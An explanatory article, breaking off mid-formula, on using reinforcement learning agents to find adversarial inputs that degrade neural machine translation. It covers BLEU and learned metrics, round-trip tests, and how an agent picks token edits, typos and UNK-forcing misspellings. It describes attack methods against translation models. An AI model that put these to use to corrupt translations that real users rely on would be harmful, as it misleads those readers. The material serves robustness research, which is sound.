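# Finding machine translation failures with black-box reinforcement learning

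## What does the agent attack, and what does BLEU measure?

Today's machine translation systems are neural networks trained on large collections of sentences paired with human translations. They do well on text that resembles their training data but can fail unexpectedly on other text. One way to search for these failures is reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The agent edits a sentence, the system translates the edited version, and the agent earns a reward if the translation has become worse by some chosen score. One such score is BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one.

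The edit can be very small. *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a Chinese headline, 耶路撒冷发生自杀爆炸事件, which a neural system correctly translates as "suicide bombing in jerusalem". The edit drops one character, 炸, as a typist might. This shortens the word for bombing, 爆炸, to 爆, which can mean the same on its own. The system then returns "eastern jerusalem explores a case of eastern europe", which omits the bombing and adds a reference to Europe that has no basis in the Chinese.

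The translator under test is the system whose failures someone is looking for. Papers usually call it the victim or target model.

### How the translator reads and writes

A neural translator works on tokens. A tokeniser first cuts the sentence into units from a fixed vocabulary, and for each unit the network looks up an embedding, a list of numbers that it learned in training. Tokens that occur in similar surroundings tend to have similar embeddings. An encoder then computes a new vector for every token, one that also depends on the rest of the sentence, and a decoder writes the translation from these vectors, one token at a time. At each step the decoder gives every token in the target vocabulary a probability, which depends on the source sentence and on the output so far. For a source X and a translation Y of m tokens,

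P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) · P(y₂ | y₁, X) · … · P(yₘ | y₁ … yₘ₋₁, X).

Decoding stops when the decoder produces an end-of-sentence symbol. Zou and colleagues attacked two designs that work this way: RNN-search (2014), which processes the source tokens one at a time, and the Transformer (2017), which processes them all in parallel.

Each output token becomes part of the input for the next, so it is hard to recover from a bad start. After producing "eastern jerusalem explores", the decoder had to continue that phrase while also translating the Chinese, which is probably part of the reason the translation ended up so different from its source.

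The simplest vocabulary is a list of the most common words. Zou and colleagues kept 30,000 per language for their word-level system. Any string outside the list becomes UNK, short for "unknown". The network therefore receives the same symbol for a rare surname and a misspelt "because", and only the context can hint at the original word.

Subwords largely remove this problem. Byte pair encoding, which Zou and colleagues used for their other systems, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in the training text into a new unit, until the vocabulary reaches the desired size, here between 33,000 and 37,000 units. Frequent words become single tokens. A rare word such as "unmergeable" may be split into "un", "merge" and "able", so the network can still use its parts. Only characters missing from the vocabulary still become UNK.

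Subwords are still vulnerable to typos, because a typo can change how the tokeniser splits a word. If "mountain" is misspelled as "mountian", a token that appeared thousands of times in the training data may be replaced by "mount" and "ian", a sequence that hardly ever appeared there. An edit to one token can thus change the number of tokens in the sentence, so Zou and colleagues run the tokeniser again on each edited sentence before they score its translation.

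### How BLEU scores a translation

BLEU compares the output with one or more references, which are human translations of the same source. It compares n-grams, sequences of n neighbouring words, with n from 1 to 4. For each n, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, counting each n-gram at most as many times as the reference contains it. Without this limit, called clipping, the output "the the the the the the" would have a perfect p₁ against the reference "the cat sat on the mat". Clipping counts only two of the six words, because "the" occurs twice in the reference.

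The score takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, that is, the fourth root of their product. Precision alone would favour very short outputs, so a brevity penalty, BP, lowers the score of any output that is shorter than its reference. With c for the length of the output and r for the length of the reference,

BLEU = 100 · BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4), where BP = min(1, e^(1 − r/c)).

Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the output is "the cat sat on a mat". Five of the six words match, so p₁ is 5/6. Of the five pairs of neighbouring words, "on a" and "a mat" are missing from the reference, which leaves 3/5. Two of the four triples match, and one of the three sequences of four. The product of the precisions is 1/12, its fourth root is about 0.537, and the brevity penalty is 1 because the lengths agree. BLEU is 53.7. The same arithmetic for some other outputs gives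 these results:

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on a mat | 5/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 53.7 |
| the cat sat on the rat | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1 | 76.0 |
| the cat sat on | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.607 | 60.7 |
| a cat was sitting upon a rug | 1/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 1 | 0 |

No human reader would rank them like this. The output with "rat" is wrong but scores highest because its wrong word comes last, so it belongs to only one n-gram of each length. The harmless "a" in the first row comes one place earlier and spoils two pairs, two triples and two sequences of four. The last row is a fair paraphrase, and if the source language has no articles, such as Chinese, it may be as good a translation as the reference. It shares one word with the reference but no pair of words, so the product is zero. Many programs smooth the score by replacing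 the zeros with small positive numbers. The default method in sacreBLEU, the program that Zou and colleagues used for their tests, would raise this output's score to about 6.6, still far below the score of the output with "rat".

Professional translations differ just as much. Zou and colleagues print four references for a Chinese sentence about a suspect in Yemen. One is "the perpetrator is currently in the custody of the yemeni authorities", and another is "yemeni authority apprehended the suspect". Scored against the first, the second would get a BLEU of zero, because the two share the words "the" and "yemeni" but no two-word sequence.

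Two things reduce the problem when BLEU is computed over a whole test set. Some test sets supply several references, and an n-gram counts as correct if any of them contains it. BLEU also adds up the matches over all sentences before it computes the precisions, so one unlucky paraphrase hardly affects the score. These help less when an agent learns from the scores of single sentences. If the original translation of a sentence already scores zero, the score can't fall, and Zou and colleagues give the agent no reward for damaging that sentence.

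BLEU scores from different test sets are hard to compare too. Before any attack, the subword Transformers in the same study scored 44.06 from Chinese to English, 34.7 from English to French and 29.05 from English to German. The Chinese–English score is higher partly because that test set has several references per sentence. Scores within that test set can be compared, and there the Transformer with a word-level vocabulary scored 41.16, about three points lower than the subword one.

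### Learned metrics, and how far BLEU still deserves trust

A learned metric scores a translation with a neural network trained to predict human ratings, instead of counting n-grams. BLEURT takes the output and the reference as input, and COMET also takes the source sentence. Such a network can in principle treat "rug" as an acceptable substitute for "mat". Quality estimation uses only the source and the output, which is useful because references exist only for sentences that somebody has already translated. The scorer may be a network trained for the purpose, such as CometKiwi, or a general language model prompted to give a rating.

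For some years researchers who compared these scores with human judgement advised against BLEU. The organisers of the 2022 comparison at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, put "Stop using BLEU" into the title of their results, a title that *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), on how to evaluate metrics, includes among its references. The 2025 round at WMT came out differently. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested 48 automatic scorers against human ratings. At the system level they measured how well a scorer picks the better of two translation systems, with an allowance for statistical certainty. At the segment level they measured how often it orders two translations of the same passage as the annotators did. Full agreement would be 1. These are some of their averages over the 14 language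 pairs with references:

| Scorer | Input | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | output, reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | source, output, reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi-22 | source, output | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| GPT-4.1 with a prompt | source, output | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Sentinel-cand | output | 0.572 | 0.494 |

A prompted language model was best at telling systems apart, but BLEU beat COMET-22 at both the system and segment levels, and also beat GPT-4.1 at the segment level. Two other metrics that do not learn from human ratings, chrF (which counts shared character sequences) and YiSi-1 (which compares embeddings), beat BLEU at the segment level.

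Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and do not claim to have explained it. They mention that the source texts were deliberately difficult and paragraph-length, and that the languages were more varied than in earlier years. A further analysis considers translation systems that tune their output to score well on metrics. On a selected set of systems, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, matching BLEU, which hardly changed. Part of COMET's deficit may therefore come from systems that had optimised for similar metrics.

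Sentinel-cand, in the last row of the table, receives neither the source nor a reference, so it cannot measure whether a translation is faithful. The organisers include it as a check on their own test. At the segment level, it still scored within 0.05 of BLEU and slightly above GPT-4.1. On this evidence, none of these scores reliably measures the quality of a single passage.

Other results favour the learned metrics. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), COMET and another learned metric, MetricX, agreed with human rankings much better than BLEU did, even though the human ratings used to train them included no Esperanto. BLEU's agreement was close to random from Spanish into Esperanto and moderate in the other direction. But learned scores can also conflict with one another. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports a paragraph-level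 correlation of −0.008, effectively zero, between xCOMET and a GPT-4.1 prompt for translation from English into Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal. The organisers used a character-overlap score for that pair instead.

Meanwhile, using language models to estimate translation quality has become more common. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes a deliberately cheap entry to the 2026 WMT round, in which a commercial model rates each segment without having to name the errors or justify its score. The organisers' findings from that round, as cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators".

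So an average fall in BLEU over thousands of sentences is reasonable evidence that something has got worse, while a fall on one sentence is a reason to read the translation. The WMT studies compare different translations of the same source, whereas an agent changes the source and keeps the old reference. That reference is still a fair standard only if the edit has kept the meaning.

### Adversarial examples and access to the translator

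An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, with its meaning kept, so that the system does much worse on it. The headline without its 炸 is one. In the notation of Zou and colleagues, the task is to find the change δ to an input X that maximises

L(X + δ) − λ · C(δ).

L is the damage to the output, and C is how much the change violates the constraints, especially the one on meaning. The number λ sets how much damage is needed to offset a given violation.

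The ways to search for δ depend on access to the translator. Someone with white-box access has the network's parameters and can use them to compute gradients. A gradient shows how much, and in which direction, a small change to each number in the network's input would move a quantity such as the probability of the correct translation. Someone with black-box access can only submit sentences and receive translations, like any customer of an online service.

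The agent that Zou and colleagues built is an in-between case. It doesn't use the translator's gradients, but it picks replacement tokens from the translator's vocabulary, favors those whose embeddings are closest to the original token's, and starts training with a copy of the translator's embeddings. A customer of a commercial translation service has access to neither the vocabulary nor the embeddings. Zou and colleagues call their method "model-agnostic", meaning that it suits translators of different designs. They use "black-box" to describe the opacity of neural networks, rather than an attacker's limited access to the translator.

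### The translation task as reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of exchanges between an agent and an environment. At each step, the agent chooses an action based on the environment's current state, and the environment responds with a new state and a number called the reward. The agent chooses according to its policy, which gives each possible action a probability in each state.

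Zou and colleagues treat the translator under test as part of the environment. With the Jerusalem headline as input, the state would consist of the headline's tokens, including any edits so far, and the agent's current position. At each position the agent either leaves the token alone or replaces it with one of its near neighbours in the vocabulary, then moves one place to the right. After the last token, the environment translates the edited headline and gives the agent a reward that grows with the fall in BLEU. Smaller rewards along the way depend on a classifier that checks whether the edited source still matches the reference. One pass from left to right is an episode; in training, an episode covers a batch of 50 sentences at once. Since the agent can't delete tokens, it could produce the typo in the headline only if 爆 were among the neighbours of 爆炸.

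Training looks for a policy that earns as much as possible over the rest of the episode. The usual measure is the discounted return,

R = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Zou and colleagues set γ to 0.99. A reward ten steps away then keeps about 90 per cent of its value, so the fall in BLEU at the end of a sentence still bears on decisions near its beginning.

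BLEU is one obstacle to using gradients, the standard tool for training neural networks, here. It counts matches between whole words, so it stays the same if the decoder's probabilities shift a little but the same words remain most likely, and it jumps when a different word becomes most likely. A function that is flat almost everywhere, with jumps in between, has no useful gradient.

The other obstacle is that the input is made of tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts the way an image's pixels can. An attacker can shift the embedding of "cat" slightly, but as Zou and colleagues point out, the result isn't guaranteed to correspond to any real token. There are also too many combinations of edits to try them all. Zou and colleagues allow up to 12 candidates per token, or 13 options including the original, so a 20-token sentence can have as many as 13²⁰ versions, roughly 2 × 10²².

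Reinforcement learning gets round the first obstacle by taking the gradient somewhere else. For a single decision, with π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, the identity behind many of its methods is

∇E[R] = E[R · ∇ log π(a | s)].

The left side is the direction in which to adjust the agent's parameters to raise the expected return E[R]. The only gradient on the right side is that of the agent's own network, weighted by the return that followed each action. The translator and BLEU enter through R, which is just a number and can come from any procedure. In effect, the agent tries actions at random, and those followed by high returns become more probable. The edits can be discrete because the policy's probabilities still vary smoothly with its parameters. Zou and colleagues use a refinement called actor-critic training, in which a second network estimates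 future rewards.

Random edits, or a search that keeps whichever edit lowers the score most, could be used instead of reinforcement learning, since they also need only scores. A search starts over with each sentence, whereas the agent applies what it learned from earlier ones. After training, the agent of Zou and colleagues can edit sentences that have no reference. Training does require references, and the translator has to process a great many edited sentences before the policy is useful.

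## When does a lower score show a translation failure?

If an edit changes what a sentence means, a good translation has to differ from the original reference, so BLEU falls. Zou and colleagues illustrate this with a pair of sentences from earlier work on adversarial examples. A translator correctly renders the original, "Two man are playing on the street corner", as "Zwei Männer spielen an einer Straßenecke". It renders the edited version, "Two man are playing frisbee in the park", as "Zwei Männer spielen frisbee im park", which is also correct apart from two missing capitals. But if the first German sentence serves as the reference, the second shares no four-word sequence with it, and its BLEU is 0. An agent rewarded for the fall in BLEU would receive the maximum reward for a translation that is correct except for its capitalization.

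So everything depends on whether the edit kept the meaning, and nobody has an agreed measure of that.

### Weighing the two losses

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed measuring the damage to the source as well as to the output. Let s(a, b) be any similarity score between 0 and 1. Call the original source x and the edited one x′, the translator's outputs for them t and t′, and the reference y. The relative degradation is

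d = (s(y, t) − s(y, t′)) / s(y, t),

or 0 if the new output scores no worse than the old one. Dividing by the starting score makes language pairs comparable: a fall from 60 to 45 and a fall from 20 to 15 both give d = 0.25. Zou and colleagues use the same fraction, with BLEU as the score, for the agent's final reward. They leave out the floor at 0, so an edit that improves the translation costs the agent something.

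Michel and colleagues recommend reporting d together with the source similarity s(x, x′). Where a single number is needed, they add the two:

S = s(x, x′) + d.

An attack succeeds if S is above 1, or equivalently if d is greater than 1 − s(x, x′), which means that the output must have lost more than the source did.

They print one successful and one unsuccessful attack, both on French-to-English translation and made by swapping or repeating letters. The similarity score is the character-based chrF. In the successful attack, "Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès" becomes "Ilss le réinvestissent dierctement en engagaent plus de procès". The reference is about putting money back into more lawsuits. The original output was already clumsy ("They direct it directly by engaging more cases"), and the new one is just "de plus." Source similarity is 0.81, a loss of 0.19, and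 d, the output's loss, is 0.84, so S is 1.65.

In the unsuccessful attack, "C'était en Juillet 1969" becomes "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969". Source similarity is 0.54 and d is 0, so S is 0.54. The formula rejects this case, but many readers would accept it. A French reader would have little trouble with the two typos; chrF is low because swaps in such a short sentence break up many of its character sequences. The output also got worse, going from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969", which leaves out the month. The reference begins "This is", and matching those words probably offset the missing month in the score.

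The criterion can also count a faithful translation as a failure. If a translator correctly follows a change of meaning, the source and output similarities fall by about the same amount, so S is close to 1 and small quirks of the similarity score determine the result. For the frisbee pair, with the first German output as the reference, chrF gives a source similarity of 0.52 and a d of 0.51, so S is 1.03. BLEU gives 0.33 and 1, so S is 1.33. By either score, the edit counts as a successful attack. A person who judged that the source pair and the output pair each had the same topic but a different meaning might give both a similarity of 0.2. Then d is 0.8 and S is exactly 1, which is not enough to count as a successful attack. The criterion is sound, but it depends on a similarity score that responds to meaning.

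### Checking the similarity scores against people

Michel and colleagues tested three automatic scores for this. They had annotators rate pairs of sentences from 0 (completely different meanings, or one sentence is meaningless) to 5 (essentially the same meaning, and both well formed). A rating of 4 allowed for unnatural expressions. Two people rated each pair, and when they disagreed, a third decided the rating.

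There were 900 French pairs, each an original source and its edited version, in three equal groups. All the edits replaced one to three words and used the translator's gradients to choose them. One group allowed any replacement word. Another allowed only the ten nearest neighbours of the original word's embedding. The last allowed only misspellings, usually made by swapping letters inside the word. The annotators also rated 1,200 English pairs, in which a reference stood beside a translation. These are the correlations with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect; METEOR is a word-matching score that can also match stems and synonyms:

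| Pairs | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French sources, all edits | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| any replacement word | 0.274 | 0.572 | 0.599 |
| nearest neighbours | 0.534 | 0.584 | 0.606 |
| misspellings | 0.274 | 0.319 | 0.383 |
| English references and outputs | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

chrF came first everywhere, but a correlation of 0.586 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings. Agreement was weakest for misspellings. As a point of reference, Michel and colleagues add that 90 per cent of the French pairs rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78. That does not mean that 90 per cent of the pairs above 78 deserve such a rating.

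Even so, measuring the source changes which attack looks best. Against a word-level Transformer from French to English, unrestricted replacement did the most damage to the output:

| Edits | Source similarity | d | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| any replacement word | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| nearest neighbours | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| misspellings | 0.87 | 0.22 | 1.09 |

Only the misspellings averaged above 1. Near neighbours did no better than arbitrary words, which matters because Zou and colleagues' agent also draws its replacements from near neighbours. Words with similar embeddings often differ in meaning. In one example, the French for "Why do this?" became "interrogate do this?".

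Zou and colleagues therefore use their discriminator, a classifier, to discourage changes of meaning during training, and they have people rate a tenth of the edited sentences on the 0–5 scale. Their control experiment with random noise shows why the ratings are needed. On Chinese sources, the character-level BLEU between original and edited sentences was 0.892, which suggests small edits. The translator's BLEU fell from 41.16 to 29.68, so d is 0.28, and d plus the character-level BLEU is 1.17. By surface overlap, the noise is a successful attack. But the human rating was only 1.39 because most of the meaning was gone, so Zou and colleagues exclude the noise from their comparison.

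### Translating back

In *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue against using the old reference at all, because even small substitutions can change what a correct translation would be. In one example, a conference chairman says in Chinese that high technology has promoted development. An edited version replaces the technology with senior leaders and "development" with "growth". An RNN-search translator translates both changes correctly, but its BLEU against the old reference drops from 39.20 to 2.86. The original and edited source sentences have a BLEU of 61.34 with each other, so Michel and colleagues' sum would be 1.54, well above the threshold for a successful attack.

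Another edited version of the same sentence does expose a translation failure. The edit replaces the word for "conference" with one for "congress", and the translator then describes the speaker as the "chairman of the npc standing committee", a committee of China's legislature that the sentence doesn't mention.

The old reference can also hide an error. Zhang and colleagues cite a case that a user reported to Google Translate's forum in October 2020. The service correctly translated "John Biden just win the election" into Chinese, but gave the same translation for "John Biden just lost the election". Because the output did not change, its BLEU score against any reference did not change either, so d is 0.

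Their alternative is the round trip. The translator under test turns the source into the target language, and a separate model turns the result back. With x̂ for the original sentence after its return and x̂′ for the edited sentence after its return, the adversarial effect is

E = s(x, x̂) − s(x′, x̂′),

where s is BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1. An edited sentence counts as an adversarial example if E reaches a chosen threshold and three other conditions hold: the edit is small, the translator handled the original well by its own reference, and the original came back well. The edited sentence needs no reference of its own.

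Suppose the original election sentence had read "just won", and the shared Chinese output had translated back to "John Biden just won the election". The original would come back intact, with a BLEU of 1. The edited sentence would come back with "won" in place of "lost" and share no four-word sequence with its back-translation, so its BLEU would be 0 and E would be 1. With the ungrammatical "win" of the actual report, both sentences would lose the same n-grams. E would be 0 and the test would find nothing, because BLEU would penalize the corrected verb form as much as the reversed election result.

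Ordinary sentences also lose a good deal in round-trip translation. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their Chinese back-translation model on the test sets themselves to make it as reliable as possible. Even so, unedited sentences came back with an average BLEU of only 62.12 when the outward model was a Transformer, and 47.34 when it was RNN-search.

### When the way back is at fault

The way-back model can fail as well. In *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022) show a Chinese sentence in which an edit replaces "huge" with "light". The translator under test translates the new sentence well, but the way-back model garbles that translation. The round-trip score falls, and the failure is wrongly attributed to the translator under test. Lai and colleagues found that fine-tuning the way-back model,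 as Zhang and colleagues had done, did not remove the problem.

Their remedy is another round trip that starts from the target language. The way-back model translates the output t′ into the source language, and the translator under test translates it forward again, giving t̂′. The reference y makes the same journey and becomes ŷ. The relative loss on this side is

d_target = (s(y, ŷ) − s(t′, t̂′)) / s(y, ŷ).

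If this loss is small, the way-back model evidently translated t′ well, so a large loss on the source side suggests that the translator under test caused it. An edited sentence counts as authentic only if its source-side loss, also taken relative to the original's score, is above one threshold and d_target is below another. Both thresholds were 0.5 for English–German and English–French. For Chinese–English the source-side threshold was 0.01, so nearly any loss exceeded it.

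The extra condition removed about 23 per cent of the Chinese–English examples that had passed the single round trip, 12.5 per cent of the English–German ones and 10.5 per cent of the English–French ones. The evidence that these were the right examples to remove is indirect. A translator trained on the filtered English–French examples scored 36.36 BLEU on noisy real-world text, compared with 35.73 for one trained on the unfiltered set.

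Some genuine failures are discarded along with the false ones. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the forward translator's errors in the last step of the new trip can disqualify a genuine example. They also count cases where both systems fail as genuine, but these are likely to be discarded too, because the way-back model's failure raises d_target.

Neither version catches a bad translation whose back-translation looks good. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), in its survey of back-translation, cites early work which found that a wrong translation of the idiom "tit for tat" could return as a perfect "tit for tat". The same work found almost no correlation between the BLEU scores of forward translations and those of round trips. *M-GATE* (2026) calls round-trip translation partly rehabilitated, citing a later study in which round-trip quality correlated with human assessments of the one-way translation.

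The newest evidence for round-trip scoring concerns whole models. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, report a rank correlation of 0.94 between round-trip scores and users' ratings for six versions of current language models. They attribute the method's earlier failures to statistical translators that copied words through unchanged, and say neural systems don't have this flaw. But an agent that looks for translation failures has to judge each sentence, and *INVAR-Agri* describes the scores' agreement with human ratings as weak for single sentences, even when the score compares meaning instead of words.

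### Scoring the new output against the new source

Quality estimation requires neither the original sentence's reference translation nor a back-translation. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to rewrite English sentences so that they translate badly. The reward compares the CometKiwi score of the original sentence and its translation with that of the rewrite and its translation. This kind of score compares "Zwei Männer spielen frisbee im park" with the English sentence about frisbee in the park, so there is no reason for the score to fall.

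A change of meaning in the rewrite therefore no longer invalidates the result. Zogaj and colleagues penalise a rewrite only if its sentence embedding's similarity to the original's falls below 0.70, and they state that faithfulness is not an explicit objective. In one example, the original describes a celebrity's attempt to "flog poshness to the little people", while the rewrite has her "slumming it with the common folk", which is close to the opposite. One can still judge whether the German or Italian translation conveys the meaning of the rewrite, although a reference translation of the original would be useless here.

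A lower score after a typo shows that a translator is fragile, because it translated the same message less well. After a free rewrite, a lower score shows only that the translator handles the new sentence less well than the old one, perhaps because the new sentence is harder for anybody to translate.

Leaving the reference out entirely is essential. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, tested learned metrics that take the source, the output and a reference. They kept a good translation fixed and swapped either its source or its reference for one from an unrelated sentence. COMET's average score for German–English was 0.890 with the correct source and reference, 0.846 with the wrong source and 0.428 with the wrong reference. Averaged over all their language pairs, the reference mattered more than ten times as much as the source. If an agent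 edits the source and scores the result with COMET and the old reference, the frisbee problem comes back almost unchanged.

A lower score can also reflect a mistake by the scorer. In the 2025 WMT comparison, CometKiwi agreed with annotators on single passages less often than BLEU did, and an agent can learn to exploit its mistakes. *INVAR-Agri* cites a study with physicians in which back-translation caught a critical error in a medication instruction more often than quality estimation did. Zogaj and colleagues had bilingual annotators check a sample. On a scale from 1 to 100, they rated translations of the originals at 56.51 and translations of the rewrites at 41.29, each against its own source, so CometKiwi's mistakes alone don't explain the fall.

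### What each test can certify

| Test | A positive result shows that | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in BLEU, old reference | the output moved away from the reference | edits that change the meaning; good paraphrases | wrong outputs that stay the same |
| Michel and colleagues' sum | the output lost more similarity than the source | changes of meaning that alter few characters | harmless typos in short sentences |
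| Round trip | the edited sentence came back less intact than the original | errors and paraphrases on the way back | errors that the way back undoes |
| Doubly round trip | the same, and the output survived a trip of its own | paraphrases on the way back | errors that the way back undoes; cases where both systems fail |
| Quality estimation | the scorer prefers the old sentence and its translation to the new pair | mistakes of the scorer; sentences that are hard for anybody | errors that the scorer cannot detect |

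To show that a translator does worse on the same message, people would have to judge both whether the edited source keeps the original meaning and whether the new output is a worse translation. In each of the two reinforcement learning studies, people made only one of these judgements. Zou and colleagues had people compare the sources but measured the translations with BLEU. Zogaj and colleagues had people rate the translations and the grammar and naturalness of the English, but did not ask them whether the rewrites kept the original meaning.

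## How does an agent learn which tokens to change?

One earlier agent attacked text classifiers instead of translation systems. In *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019) trained a network to misspell and paraphrase film reviews and news items until a classifier put them in the wrong category.

*Extend Adversarial Policy Against Neural Machine Translation via Unknown Token* (Zou, Huang and Chen, 2025) extended the translation agent that Zou and colleagues had built earlier to spelling changes, and named it RL-attacker. Its training involves two networks, the agent and a discriminator that checks whether an edited source still matches the original reference. The translator's parameters stay fixed.

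### State, action and replacement

The state consists of a position t and a batch of 50 tokenised sentences, padded to the same length and including any edits so far. At each position, the agent decides for each sentence whether to edit the token there or leave it alone. It can't return to an earlier token.

The actor, the part of the agent that decides whether to edit each token, receives the whole sentence and, separately, the current token with its two neighbours. It outputs one probability for editing the token and one for leaving it.

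Zou and colleagues list the possible replacements before training starts. For every token in the translator's vocabulary, they find the 12 tokens with the nearest embeddings, measured by straight-line distance. The radius ε is the average of these distances over the whole vocabulary. A token's candidates are whichever of its 12 nearest neighbours lie within that radius. If ε is 1.0, a token with neighbours at distances of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.2 has two candidates. A token whose nearest neighbour lies at 1.1 has none, so its only replacement is UNK.

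UNK is a symbol inside the translator, so the agent has to write a real string that the vocabulary doesn't contain. For English, it uses a routine from Michel and colleagues, which swaps two neighbouring letters inside a word of more than three letters and tries again if the result is in the vocabulary. If no swap works, or the word is too short, the routine repeats the last letter until the string is unknown. "Because" might become "becuase", and "cat" might become "catt". For Chinese, the agent writes a homophone.

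The radius often leaves few candidates. In 2025 Zou and colleagues counted them for the 500 most frequent source tokens of several translators, using ten neighbours instead of 12. An English–German translator with a separate vocabulary for each language averaged 3.34 candidates per token. When the two languages shared a vocabulary, the average fell to 1.01. The average was highest, at 7.48, when the translator used the embeddings of mBART, a multilingual language model.

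The agent learns only which tokens to change. When a token has several candidate replacements, the program picks one at random during training and always takes the nearest one after training.

This keeps the learning problem small, with two actions per token instead of up to 13. But the agent can't learn that one particular neighbour of a word reliably breaks the translation while the others are harmless. It learns how much damage a random neighbour does on average at that place in the sentence. The nearest neighbour probably changes the meaning less than a random one does, and perhaps the translation too, but Zou and colleagues don't report how much the two differ.

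### The reward

After each position, the discriminator compares every source sentence in the batch with its reference and estimates the probability that they match. If it classifies the pair as a match, the sentence survives, and the probability becomes its survival reward, r_s. If not, r_s is 0 and the sentence drops out. Later actions on that sentence have no effect, and it receives no further reward, even if BLEU falls.

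When the agent reaches the end, the translator translates the edited sentences. Each survivor then also earns r_d, the relative degradation of its BLEU score. For a batch of N sentences, the reward at position t is

- −1, if the discriminator has rejected all N sentences, which ends the episode at once;
- the mean of a · r_s over the batch, if some sentences survive and t is not the last position;
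- the mean of a · r_s + b · r_d over the batch, if some sentences survive and t is the last position.

Zou and colleagues set a to 0.5 and b to 10 to keep the two kinds of reward at a similar size, because the agent receives the survival reward at every position but the reward for damage only once.

In an invented example, a batch contains one sentence of three tokens, and the agent edits all three. The discriminator's probability of a match is 0.9 after the first edit, 0.8 after the second and 0.7 after the third. BLEU falls from 40 to 30, so r_d is 0.25. The first two rewards are 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.40. The third is 0.5 · 0.7 + 10 · 0.25 = 2.85.

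The return at a position is its reward plus 0.99 times the return at the next position. Computed backwards, the returns are 2.85, then 0.40 + 0.99 · 2.85 = 3.22, then 0.45 + 0.99 · 3.22 = 3.64.

If the agent had left the sentence alone and the discriminator had given it 0.95 each time, the return from the first position would have been 1.41, so the three edits were worth making. If the discriminator had rejected the sentence after the second edit, the rewards would have been 0.45 and −1, and that return would have been −0.54.

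The balance between preserving meaning and damaging the translation shifts with the length of the sentence. Suppose an edit to the first of 20 tokens lowers the discriminator's probability by 0.1 from then on. This reduces the reward by 0.05 at each of the 20 positions, or by 0.91 in total after discounting. To make up for that, the relative degradation has to rise by 0.11, which is 4.4 BLEU points for a translation that starts at 40. At the last token, the same drop in probability reduces the reward by 0.05 only once, and a fall of 0.2 BLEU points makes up for it. The reward therefore favours edits near the end of a sentence, unless early edits do far more damage. Zou and colleagues don't report where in the sentence the agent tends to make its edits.

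In a real batch, each reward is a mean over 50 sentences, which makes it less erratic but less informative about any one edit. If one translation collapses completely, with an r_d of 1, and the other 49 stay the same, the final reward rises by only 10/50, or 0.2. All the decisions in the batch share credit for this increase, including those that didn't cause it, so the agent can only learn patterns that recur over many batches.

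### From rewards to a policy

The simplest policy-gradient method makes each action more probable in proportion to the return that followed it. That would work badly here, because the agent receives a positive reward at every position while the sentence survives, whichever action it takes. Most returns are positive, so almost any action the agent tried would become more probable.

It is better to compare the return with what was to be expected in that state. The agent has a second output for this, the critic, which estimates the return from the current state. The critic shares the actor's input layers and encoder but has its own final layers. Its estimate is V(s), and the difference between the actual return and the estimate is the advantage:

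A_t = R_t − V(s_t).

Subtracting V(s) doesn't bias the gradient, because V(s) doesn't depend on the action. Averaged over the actions that the policy might take, the subtracted term is

V(s) · Σ π(a | s) · ∇ log π(a | s) = V(s) · ∇ Σ π(a | s) = V(s) · ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over the possible actions, whose probabilities always add up to 1. The average direction of learning stays the same, and a good estimate makes the individual steps less noisy.

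In the invented episode, suppose that the critic had estimated a return of 3 at every position:

| Position | Survival probability | Reward | Return | Critic's estimate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.64 | 3.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 3.22 | 3.00 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 3.00 | −0.15 |

The update makes the agent more likely to edit the first two tokens in a similar situation and less likely to edit the last one. Although BLEU fell by a quarter, the last edit becomes less likely because the critic's estimate at that position was slightly higher than the result.

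The actor's objective at each position, which training tries to raise, is

L^π = log π(a_t | s_t) · A_t.

The critic's loss, which training tries to lower, is half the squared error of its estimate:

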